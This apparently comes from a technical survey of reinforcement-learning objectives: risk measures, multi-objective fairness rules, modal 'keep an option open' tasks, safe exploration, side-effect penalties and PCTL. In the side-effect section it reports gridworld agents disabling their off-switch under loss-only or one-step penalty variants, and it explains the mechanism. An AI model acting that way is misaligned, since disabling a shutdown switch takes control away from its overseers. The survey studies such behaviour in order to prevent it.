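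The error arises because, in the method, the opponent picks the weights before the agent picks its policy. A real agent fixes its policy first, and the opponent then picks the weights that hurt it most. Moving second lets the agent respond to the weights, which no actual policy can do. The agent takes the cautious action if the weight on the first state is below 0.6 and the bold action if it is above 0.6. The opponent does best at exactly 0.6, where both actions score 4. Because the actions tie there, the method may also return the bold policy, whose true CVaR is −14.

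A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the approximation doesn't cause the error. Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier authors missed the error because the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. A similar published formula for entropic value at risk is wrong even for that. They supply a correct formula for evaluation, but it also fails when used to optimise.

The approach does work for value at risk, whose formula has a maximum over risk levels where CVaR's has a minimum, because two maximisations can be done in either order. This is compatible with Marthe and colleagues' negative result, which concerns methods that plan on the original states alone. CVaR methods that track the return so far also avoid the flaw.

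### Recent work on aggregation and whole distributions

In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the rewards unchanged but replace their discounted sum with other summaries of the rewards in a run, such as the maximum, minimum, mean or variance. Many of these summaries can be computed recursively. The mean, for instance, can be computed by updating a running count and sum with each reward, then dividing the sum by the count at the end. Tang and colleagues derive a Bellman equation for any summary of this form and build it into standard learning algorithms.

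In a simulated lunar landing, the agent that maximised its lowest reward descended cautiously, while the one that maximised its highest reward fired its engines aggressively and risked crashing. An agent penalised for variance stayed in the air until the run ended, because landing and crashing both produce large rewards, which raise the variance.

These summaries describe the spread of rewards within one run, whereas CVaR and the usual variance penalty describe the spread of returns across runs. If one coin toss determines whether a policy receives 0 at every step or 10 at every step, its rewards don't vary within a run, but its returns vary greatly across runs. Chance also complicates the recursions. If two independent rewards are each 0 or 10 with equal probability, the expected maximum is 7.5, but the maximum of the expected rewards is 5. Tang and colleagues discuss this gap and leave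 a full treatment to future work.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the standard planning algorithms to work on the distribution of returns across runs, and adds a quantity called the stock to the state. Because this enlarges the state, the limits that Marthe and colleagues proved no longer apply in the same form.

Risk attitudes also matter when an agent learns by imitation. Most imitation methods match the expert's occupancy measure, and so its average return, but not its degree of caution. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose matching the expert's whole distribution of returns. They measure the mismatch by Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ε, the mean returns differ by at most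 ε and the CVaRs at level α by at most ε/α.

Policies that look only at the current state and time step may not be able to closely match the expert's distribution of returns. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step problem, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, in which every such policy's return distribution is at least 0.5 away from the expert's. A policy that also tracks the return so far can always match the expert's distribution exactly.

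## Several objectives ranked, balanced or shared fairly

Risk measures score the distribution of a single return. Alice may care about several returns, such as one for each customer of a delivery service. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. The total number of deliveries rises, but service to some places gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, the agent starts to neglect others.

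### Rules for ranking lists of returns

Suppose there are k rewards R₁, …, Rₖ with expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every return and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and these policies form the Pareto front. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. For example, if three policies give two users expected returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (3, 6), none of them dominates another. Alice needs a further rule to choose between them, and the usual rules disagree:

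| Rule | What it compares | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | J₁ + J₂ | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Lexicographic | J₁, with J₂ only to break ties | first | second | third |
| Max-min | min(J₁, J₂) | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Threshold counting | How many of J₁ ≥ 3 and J₂ ≥ 5 hold | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nash welfare | √(J₁J₂) | 0 | 4 | 4.24 |
| Gini welfare | 0.7 × the lower + 0.3 × the higher | 3 | 4 | 3.9 |

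Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, which must not be negative. If one user's rewards double, every policy's Nash welfare rises by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't depend on the units of each reward, as it does with max-min. Nash and Gini welfare also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, meaning that they rise when some return moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Such transfers don't change an equally weighted sum.

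### Only a weighted sum has a Markov reward

Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on J₁, …, Jₖ, then so does the reward w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ for some fixed weights. The weights may be zero or negative. The proof has three steps:

1. The ranking depends only on the list of returns, so policies with the same list tie. Any single reward R that reproduces the ranking must give them the same expected return.
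2. Start from an occupancy measure inside the polytope, away from its faces, and consider a direction v that changes none of the k returns. A small step along v reaches the occupancy measure of another policy. The two policies tie, so R · v = 0.
3. Therefore R · v = 0 whenever R₁ · v, …, Rₖ · v are all 0. By linear algebra, J must then equal w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

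The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries over a finite set of outcomes by expected utility. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, up to a constant. In Skalse and Abate's version, rewards replace people and trajectories replace outcomes. But there may be infinitely many trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't hold in general under those conditions, so Skalse and Abate's version needed a separate proof.

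A Markov reward can express a nonlinear rule only if the rule reduces to a weighted sum of the rewards in the given environment. A lexicographic rule reduces to one if the lower-priority rewards never break a tie, because each either gives every policy the same return or ranks policies in the same order as the top reward or in the reverse order. A max-min rule reduces to one if the same reward gives the lowest return for every policy. Max-min also reduces to a weighted sum if all the rewards rank policies the same way, a case that Skalse and Abate's corollary omits. For example, if J₁ = p and J₂ = 2p − 0.5, neither return is always lower, but the smaller of the two always rises with p, so R₁ alone ranks policies correctly.

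Threshold counting, which scores a policy by the number of thresholds it meets, can be expressed as a Markov reward only if all policies meet the same thresholds. With k thresholds, there are at most k + 1 different scores. But if a Markov reward ranks one policy above another, mixtures of the two take infinitely many values in between.

### Fair on average or fair in every run

Suppose an agent must give a reward of 1 to one of two users and nothing to the other. If it chooses user 1 with probability p, the users' expected returns are p and 1 − p. The smaller return is largest at p = 0.5, where both equal 0.5. Always choosing user 1 and always choosing user 2 tie, because each makes the smaller return 0. No Markov reward can rank a mixture of two tied policies above both of them, so none reproduces this ranking.

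This is max-min as an outer objective, min(E[G₁], E[G₂]). The inner objective, E[min(G₁, G₂)], is 0 for every policy because one user always gets nothing. Fan and colleagues use the same payoffs with Nash welfare and add a policy that gives both users slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49. The outer version prefers the coin toss, by 0.5 to 0.49. The inner version prefers sharing, by 0.49 to 0. Fan and colleagues choose the inner version because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every run. (Whether a fair coin is already fair is a separate dispute.)

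Now let the agent choose twice, without discounting, in a state that doesn't show which round it is. Tossing a coin each time gives each user an expected total of 1, and no policy can raise the smaller expectation above that. But the two tosses favour different users only half the time, so the expected minimum is 0.5. No memoryless policy can do better, because one that favours a given user with probability p has an expected minimum of 2p(1 − p), which is never above 0.5. An agent that remembers whom it favoured first and then favours the other user gets a minimum of 1 in every run.

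The agent doesn't need memory here if the state includes the round number, because it can favour user 1 in the first round and user 2 in the second. But if the user in the first round is picked at random, an agent without memory gets 0.5 again.

Skalse and Abate remark that the best max-min policy may need to depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received, though the theorem doesn't rely on this remark. It is true of the inner version, but they define max-min on expected returns. Since stationary randomised policies reach every occupancy measure, memory can raise the smallest expected return only if the agent isn't allowed to randomise. For example, suppose the choice between the two users repeats forever with γ = 0.9. Always favouring one user leaves the other with 0. Alternating, which needs memory, gives them 5.26 and 4.74, while tossing a coin each time gives both an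 expected return of 5.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) argue in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that policies with a record of past rewards are fairer than stationary ones. They apply Gini welfare to expected returns, so the same qualification applies, and such a record can help only agents that don't randomise.

### Absolute priorities

Suppose Alice wants the can-collecting robot to need as few rescues as possible, and to collect cans only as a second priority. Idling needs no rescues and collects nothing. Working carefully needs no rescues and collects 3 cans. Working fast needs 0.1 rescues on average and collects 8 cans. Alice therefore ranks working carefully first, idling second and working fast last.

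A single reward that subtracts W for each rescue gives these policies returns of 3, 0 and 8 − 0.1W. Careful comes first if W is above 50, and the whole order is right if W is above 80. A large enough W works in any finite MDP, because there are finitely many deterministic policies. If W exceeds the largest difference between their second returns divided by the smallest nonzero difference between their first returns, the reward ranks every deterministic policy correctly, and every optimal policy is lexicographically optimal. But how large W must be depends on the environment. If working fast needed only 0.01 rescues, W would have to exceed 500 for careful to come first.

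No W reproduces Alice's full order once randomised policies are included. With W = 100, a policy that works fast 10% of the time and carefully otherwise needs 0.01 rescues on average and collects 3.5 cans. It therefore scores 2.5 and beats idling, but Alice ranks idling higher because it never needs a rescue. With W = 1,000, the same mistake occurs for policies that work fast less than about 3% of the time.

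No real-valued score, however complicated, reproduces the order. For every rescue level from 0 up to 0.1, the robot has two policies that collect different numbers of cans: one mixes working fast with working carefully, and the other mixes working fast with idling. The score must give these two policies different values, which leaves an interval between them, and the intervals for different rescue levels can't overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so every rescue level would have its own fraction. This is impossible, because one can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the rescue levels between 0 and 0.1. Outer objectives therefore can't express lexicographic orders either, and one has to state these orders as direct rankings of lists of returns.

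### Policies that no weighting selects

Weighted sums can also miss Pareto-optimal policies. With a weight of w on user 1 and 1 − w on user 2, the policies in the table include (10, 0), which scores 10w, (4, 4), which scores 4, and (3, 6), which scores 6 − 3w. For (4, 4) to score highest, w would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 2/3, so no weighting selects it. This happens because (4, 4) lies in a concave part of the Pareto front. Vamplew and colleagues cite this limitation in arguing against scalar reward.

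Randomising between policies fills the dents. Choosing (10, 0) with probability 0.2 and (3, 6) otherwise gives (4.4, 4.8) on average, which is better for both users than (4, 4). With randomised policies, the achievable lists form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weighting. Dents still matter if the designer wants a deterministic policy or cares about individual runs. User 2, for example, may well prefer a policy that gives (4, 4) in every run to a mixture that gives them nothing in a fifth of runs.

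Like a penalty that stands in for a constraint, a weighting can make the right policy optimal without making it the only optimum. The max-min optimum chooses (10, 0) with probability 3/13 and (3, 6) otherwise, which gives both users about 4.62. It is optimal only under the weighting that puts 6/13 on user 1, but under that weighting (10, 0), (3, 6) and all their mixtures tie.

Siddique and colleagues define the convex coverage set as the policies that are best for some weighting of the objectives, and prove that it contains the policies that maximise Gini welfare. The result holds only if randomised policies are allowed. Among the three deterministic policies, Gini welfare is highest for (4, 4), which is outside the set.

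### Several rewards with minimum levels

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks what a designer gains by using several rewards to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Each reward has a minimum expected return, and a policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum. Unlike in a constrained MDP, there is nothing further to maximise.

This solves the meal problem, where Alice wants Bob to have one fish meal and one meat meal. One reward counts fish meals, the other counts meat meals, and each must average at least 1. One meal of each kind passes in either order, but two of the same kind fail because the other count is 0.

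Miura proves that suitable rewards exist exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of acceptable policies. Deterministic policies meet this condition because their occupancy measures are corners of the polytope of all occupancy measures, and a corner is never a weighted average of other points. The only exception is when an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure. When suitable rewards exist, one per unacceptable policy is enough.

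A single reward with a minimum level can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones only if no average of acceptable policies is also an average of unacceptable ones. In the meal problem, the midpoint of the two acceptable policies is also an average of unacceptable ones, so no such reward exists.

But every mixture of acceptable policies also meets the minimums. If Bob tosses a coin at each meal to choose between fish and meat, he averages one of each per day and meets both minimums, but he eats the same food twice on half of all days. The result is about sorting policies into two classes, and Miura leaves full rankings to later work.

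### Is one number the general case?

Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising one cumulative reward, and argue that a solution to the general problem also solves its special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since a scalar is a list with one entry.

For rules based on expected returns, Skalse and Abate's theorem supports the reply. Lists of rewards with a rule for ranking them can express every objective that a Markov reward can, and many that it can't. But Vamplew and colleagues go too far when they claim that multi-objective methods can directly optimise any desired measure of utility, because some measures are computationally intractable to optimise.

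They also point out that evolution selects for reproduction alone but has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst. The brain assigns more value to food as hunger rises, which they take as evidence against a single objective. But a Markov reward can depend on hunger if the state includes it.

They have a better argument about changing priorities. An agent that learns each return separately can switch to a new trade-off almost at once, while one that has received only the total has to learn again. They also expect designers to get the trade-off wrong at first, so they recommend that people repeatedly review the outcomes and adjust it. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

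None of this refutes the claim that maximising a scalar could produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation.

### Algorithms for priorities and fair shares

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns a separate estimate of future return for each reward. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose estimated return on the first reward is within a small tolerance τ of the best, then keeps the best of those on the second reward, and so on. In finite problems this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is smaller than the gaps between the true action values. (As printed, the condition also counts ties as gaps, which would exclude every case where a lower priority matters, but it makes sense if limited to nonzero gaps.) Designers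 rarely know these gaps. With a larger τ, the eventual loss on the top reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 0.1 for τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues also built versions that adjust the policy directly, using Lagrange multipliers. They compared these and their value-based method with methods for constrained problems in three simulations, with safety as the top priority. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the value-based method earned the most reward of the methods that stayed fairly safe. In a grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest method but earned no reward, while the multiplier versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more. In dense traffic, no method was much safer than acting at random, and the lexicographic agents improved their second objective instead.

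Adding thresholds makes the problem harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Bellman equation doesn't apply and that earlier methods were heuristics that had no guarantees and sometimes failed even to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new method that optimises the policy directly.

For max-min, one can search for the weights, because the largest achievable minimum equals the best weighted sum under the least favourable weighting (a value of 4.62 in the example above). *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that alternates between updating the weights and improving the policy, with a bonus for randomness. It achieved a higher minimum than the baselines in experiments that included traffic signal control. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective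 (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) had already adapted several standard deep learning algorithms to treat users equitably.

If an outer objective is a smooth function of J₁, …, Jₖ, an agent can also follow its gradient, as Skalse and Abate suggest. This amounts to using a weighted sum whose weights change during training. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one typically cannot get unbiased estimates of this gradient from samples. Estimating the score itself can run into a similar problem. In the two-user choice, the smaller of the two users' expected returns under a coin toss is 0.5, but the smaller return in every run is 0, so averaging it over runs gives 0.

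The inner version is harder to solve than the outer version, which has an efficient solution. Fan and colleagues consider an agent that hands out items one at a time, each to one of several users. For this agent, maximising expected Nash welfare means finding the best division of indivisible goods, and even getting within a certain constant factor of the best one is NP-hard.

Their algorithm keeps a running total for each user and picks the action that gives the highest welfare when predicted future returns are added to those totals. They prove that its estimates converge. In two simulations it clearly beat the best fixed weighting, mixtures of policies that each serve one user, and a version that ignored the running totals.

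### Learning several objectives from people's choices

Designers often learn a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. The usual method assumes one underlying utility and often discards a pair if the person can't choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "incomparable" as an informative answer, separate from "equally good". For example, two drives may be incomparable because one is faster and the other is safer, so neither is better on both objectives.

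Their model gives each trajectory one utility per objective. It uses the differences between two trajectories' utilities to assign probabilities to four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The score for preferring a trajectory grows with the sum of the differences, and the score for "incomparable" grows with their spread. With one choice of the model's constants, a trajectory that is better by 2 on both speed and safety is preferred with probability 66%. If it is better by 2 on speed but worse by 2 on safety, "incomparable" is the most likely answer, at 78%. If the two trajectories are equal on both, "equally good" is the most likely answer, at 48%.

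Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the right behaviour in such cases can have a loss that is convex in the utility differences. When one option is faster but less safe than another, or safer but slower, the model must predict "incomparable". The midpoint between those two differences is no difference at all, for which it must predict "equally good". Without convexity, training may settle on a fit that isn't the best one. The number of objectives also has to be set in advance, and the model learns a set of trade-offs, so someone still has to choose a rule for picking one policy.

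GX-Chen and colleagues treat the reward people want as uncertain. They draw several actions from the policy, take the best action's score under each possible reward, and average these scores. In the two-user problem with two draws, always favouring one user scores 0.5 and tossing a coin scores 0.75. More generally, if there are m equally likely rewards and a different action is acceptable under each, the only optimal policy chooses each of those m actions with probability 1/m. An inner objective applied to a single choice can't make such a policy the only optimal one, because some deterministic choice is always at least as good.

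## Requirements to keep an option open

Alice might tell the can-collecting robot to return to its dock, or she might tell it always to be able to return. A robot that leaves and never comes back breaks the first instruction, but it obeys the second if it could have returned from everywhere it went. Obeying the second instruction depends on routes the robot doesn't take, so a complete record of its movements may not show whether it obeyed.

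Skalse and Abate call tasks of the second kind modal, borrowing a distinction from philosophy. "Nothing travels faster than light" describes what happens, while "nothing can travel faster than light" makes a stronger claim about what is possible. An ordinary reward depends only on what happens.

### A reward that depends on the map

A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) depends on the state s, the action a and the transition function τ, which lists all transition probabilities. The same action in the same state can therefore receive different rewards in different environments. One of Skalse and Abate's examples gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't reach its starting state.

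They call a modal reward vacuous if some single ordinary reward orders policies the same way under every transition function. For example, a modal reward that only doubled all the payoffs in some environments would be vacuous. Their theorem then has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any one transition function, some ordinary reward orders policies in the same way.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does so under all transition functions.

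Fixing τ and setting R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ) proves the first part. The second part follows immediately from the definition of "vacuous", so an example is still needed to show that there is a particular modal task that ordinary rewards can't encode.

### Five rooms

Suppose a building has five rooms with one-way doors, and the robot can also wait in any room.

| Room | Doors lead to | Way back to the dock? | Way back if the office door is locked? |
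|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Hall | Yes | Yes |
| Hall | Dock, lab, cellar | Yes | Yes |
| Lab | Office | Yes | No |
| Office | Hall | Yes | No |
| Cellar | Nowhere | No | No |

A backward search finds the rooms with a way back to the dock. It starts a list with the dock, adds every room that has a door into a listed room, and repeats until there is nothing to add. This adds the hall, then the office, then the lab, but never the cellar.

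If Alice wants the robot to visit the office without losing its way back, she can give it a reward of 1 for arriving in the office and −1 for arriving in the cellar. If someone then locks the door from the office to the hall, the search stops after the dock and the hall. The office drops off the list, and so does the lab, although the lab's own door hasn't changed.

A robot can stay at the dock, which scores 0, or go through the hall and the lab to the office and wait there. With γ = 0.9, the trip scores 0.81 under Alice's reward, whether or not the office door is locked. The trip also scores 0.81 under the modal reward while the door is open. If the door is locked, the robot loses 1 on entering the lab and another 1 on entering the office, so the trip scores −0.9 + 0.81 × (1 − 1) = −0.9. Locking the door therefore reverses the correct ranking, but the trip still scores higher than staying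 under Alice's reward.

No other ordinary reward fixes this. Neither policy uses the office door, so each produces the same trajectory, and gets the same return, in both versions of the building. An ordinary reward therefore can't rank the trip higher in one version and staying higher in the other. Neither can a reward that depends on the entire past, nor any fixed objective that depends only on the distribution of trajectories.

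### Whether the designer knows the map

A designer who has a plan of the building can use an ordinary reward. Each version of the building has one that gives exactly the right ordering, and a computer can find it in time proportional to the number of rooms and doors. Skalse and Abate therefore overstate the work for this designer when they object that the designer would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can return. Their better argument is that reinforcement learning is meant for unknown environments, so a method that needs a model is arguably not reinforcement learning.

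The agent can also learn the relevant facts about the map for itself, using a method that Skalse and Abate outline. The designer defines an auxiliary reward R₁ of 1 for entering the starting state, with a discount factor close to 1. Let V₁*(s) be the best return on R₁ that any policy could get from state s. The designer multiplies the task reward for each step by tanh V₁*(s′), where s′ is the next state. This factor is 0 if the agent cannot return to the starting state from s′, and close to 1 if there is a reasonably short way back. The agent learns V₁* at the same time as the main task. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge in small problems, but leave building and testing it to future work.

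The multiplication is safe only if the task rewards aren't negative. If the robot gets a reward of −1 at each step, moving to the cellar raises the reward to 0 forever, so the method can reward the robot for trapping itself.

With this method, the designer writes one formula for computing payoffs in all buildings, and the agent fills in the numbers for each building. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to fixed lists of payoffs.

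Modal instructions may also be more robust than ordinary ones. If an agent trains in a simulator that underestimates some risks, Skalse and Abate suggest telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state, not only the unsafe states themselves. One way to do this is to subtract V₁*(s′) from the reward, where R₁ now gives 1 for entering an unsafe state and its discount factor is 0.7. If the agent can reach an unsafe state with certainty, but only once, the penalty is 1 when that state is one step away and about 0.24 when it is five steps away.

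### Two meanings of "able"

"The robot is able to return" could mean that, from every state the robot visits, its own policy has a positive chance of reaching the dock. It could also mean that some policy has a positive chance of reaching the dock from each of those states, even if the robot never follows that policy.

A robot that goes to the office and waits there forever satisfies the second reading but not the first, because the door to the hall stays open but the robot never uses it.

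Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it. In the waiting robot's chain, the office leads only to itself, whether or not the door is locked. The two versions of the building therefore produce the same chain from the dock, and no formula about that chain can distinguish them. So PCTL, a logic for statements about the probabilities of trajectories, cannot express the second reading if it is applied only to the chain.

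The first reading also removes the distinction Alice was trying to make between being able to return and eventually returning. In a finite environment, if a stationary policy has a positive chance of returning from every state it can reach, it returns with probability 1.

A logic can express the second reading only if it can refer to choices the agent could make. Skalse and Abate point out that linear temporal logic can't, because its statements describe only what actually happens. Computation tree logic can refer to the different paths from a state. While the office door is open, "some path leads to the dock" is true in each of the five rooms except the cellar.

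When chance or other agents affect the outcome, the existence of a path isn't enough, because the robot may not be able to make sure that it follows that path. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced, refers to strategies instead. Alice's requirement becomes

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F dock

where G means "always", F means "eventually", and ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ means "the robot has a strategy that ensures, whatever the others do, that". The formula requires a strategy that keeps the robot in places from which it has a strategy for getting back. The second strategy may differ from the first, so the robot need not actually return. To check one particular policy, one tests the inner part, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F dock, in every state that the policy can visit. Probabilistic versions require only that a strategy succeed with at least a stated probability. Strategy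 logic gives strategies names, so that a formula can refer to the same one more than once.

### Exploring with a way back

Many exploration methods assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly violates this assumption. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces the assumption with a requirement based on the second reading. The agent has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible environments. At a random time, someone recalls the agent, and it switches from its exploration policy to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy gets the agent home with probability at least δ.

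They reject three simpler definitions:

- A list of safe states and actions isn't enough. A shortcut with a 1% chance of breaking the robot is fairly safe to use once, but not to use forever.
- It isn't enough that a way back certainly exists. Suppose the office has two exits, one leading to the hall and the other to the cellar, and the robot can't tell which is which. Any return policy then has a 50% chance of failing.
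- Averaging the possible environments can hide the danger. If a door is equally likely to be permanently open or permanently locked, the average is a door that opens on half of all attempts. A robot that keeps trying would always get through that door, but it has a 50% chance of never getting through the real one.

The definition averages over recall times, which makes it weaker than it may sound. Suppose the chance of recall is 10% at each step. A robot that waits at the dock for 20 steps and then heads for the cellar is 0.9-safe, because the recall will probably come before it gets there. But if the recall comes later, the robot is certain to trap itself.

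Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The agent first solves an ordinary MDP to find a return policy, then a constrained MDP to find an exploration policy, and repeats both after every step as it learns more. The stricter condition can make the agent too cautious. In one small grid, a move had a 20% chance of leaving no way back, and the method overestimated that risk by a factor of two.

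Another simulation placed a rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. Its score was how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps. Without a safety requirement, it scored 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater. With δ at 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, it scored 7,680, 12,660 and 35,975. Keeping a way back helped the rover explore, though this was a single map. It also slowed planning from 1.6 seconds per step to roughly 5 to 11. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees for deterministic environments with less computation.

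### Penalties for lost options

Some tasks can't be done without irreversible steps. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an omelette, which requires broken eggs. A strict rule against irreversible steps would forbid the omelette however much Alice wanted it. They instead subtract a penalty β·d from the task reward, where d compares the current state s with a baseline state b and β sets the price. Their measure is relative reachability:

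d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the best policy for reaching x gets there from s. Without discounting, R(s; x) is the probability that this policy ever reaches x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states.

When the office door is locked, the robot can reach all five rooms from the dock, two from the lab and one from the cellar. With the dock as the baseline, the penalty is 3/5 in the lab and 4/5 in the cellar. When the door is open, the penalty in the lab is 0. The formula is the same in both cases, but its values depend on the map, so this is a modal reward.

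A simpler penalty, 1 − R(s; b), depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. With the door locked, it is 1 in both the lab and the cellar. It is also the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one gridworld, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and any push made the exact original state unreachable. The simpler penalty therefore didn't stop the agent from getting the box permanently stuck in a corner, but relative reachability did.

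The choice of baseline can cause mistakes of its own:

| Baseline | What it compares with the current state | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
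| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A driver on a winding road would crash by doing nothing, so spilling coffee in the car costs nothing |

Krakovna and colleagues observed the first two mistakes in experiments and described the third as a possible problem. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in all three of their main gridworlds. However, they chose β for each gridworld by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best true performance, which a designer usually can't measure.

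Attainable utility preservation replaces the reachability of states with the returns that the agent could get on a set of auxiliary rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for action a in state s as

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the best return on auxiliary reward i after the given action. They divide this by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, multiply it by λ and subtract the result from the task reward. The auxiliary rewards can be random, because damage such as broken equipment gets in the way of many different goals, probably including the right one. They used 30 by default, but five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box task.

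Turner and colleagues use the absolute value so that the agent is penalised for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch increases what the agent can attain, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. The full method passed all five of their gridworld tests, while a version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. The original form of relative reachability failed two tests. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and its focus on losses, and expect it to pass with their choices for both. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also impede changes that the designer wants.

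The penalty also applies to finishing the task, because the agent can't earn auxiliary reward once the episode ends. Reaching a goal worth 1 therefore earns only 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default λ = 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

A version that looks only one step ahead makes the opposite mistake, and in the tests it disabled the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, its attainable return is 250. If it does nothing now, its attainable return is 249, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the returns from staying on and being off differ by 250. Comparing outcomes over several steps of doing nothing solves the problem, but requires a model of the environment.

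*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and its side effects were the damage it did to existing green patterns. The method used a single auxiliary reward, which a small neural network learned from random exploration. In four tasks, the agent's side effects were about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of what the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. The agent earned more reward than that algorithm in the first two tasks, less in the third and about the same in the fourth. These results come from the levels on which the agents had trained. In a separate test, raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving.

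They also prove that keeping the starting state reachable would limit the damage to the designer's true objective. But they note that this is often impossible, because many environments change irreversibly.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the Qᵢ with any scores that a group of overseers gives to actions. The method raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one. If a sufficiently cautious agent does no harm, this adjustment keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target. The scores need not measure what the agent could still do, so the method may not keep options open.

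## Probabilistic branching-time logic as a specification

Formal verification checks whether systems meet their specifications. Researchers in the field usually write a requirement as a logical formula. A policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so they don't need to rank policies. A standard language for systems that involve chance is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994).

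A chance constraint applies once, at the start of a run. If Alice requires a 90% chance that a robot recharges in time, the constraint still allows a policy that leaves the robot with no chance after an unlucky first move, as long as such moves are rare. In PCTL she can require the 90% chance to hold at every later moment too.

### Syntax and meaning

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a trajectory. Kučera and Stražovský, in *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, give essentially this grammar, without the step limit k:

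Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | P≥p [φ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂

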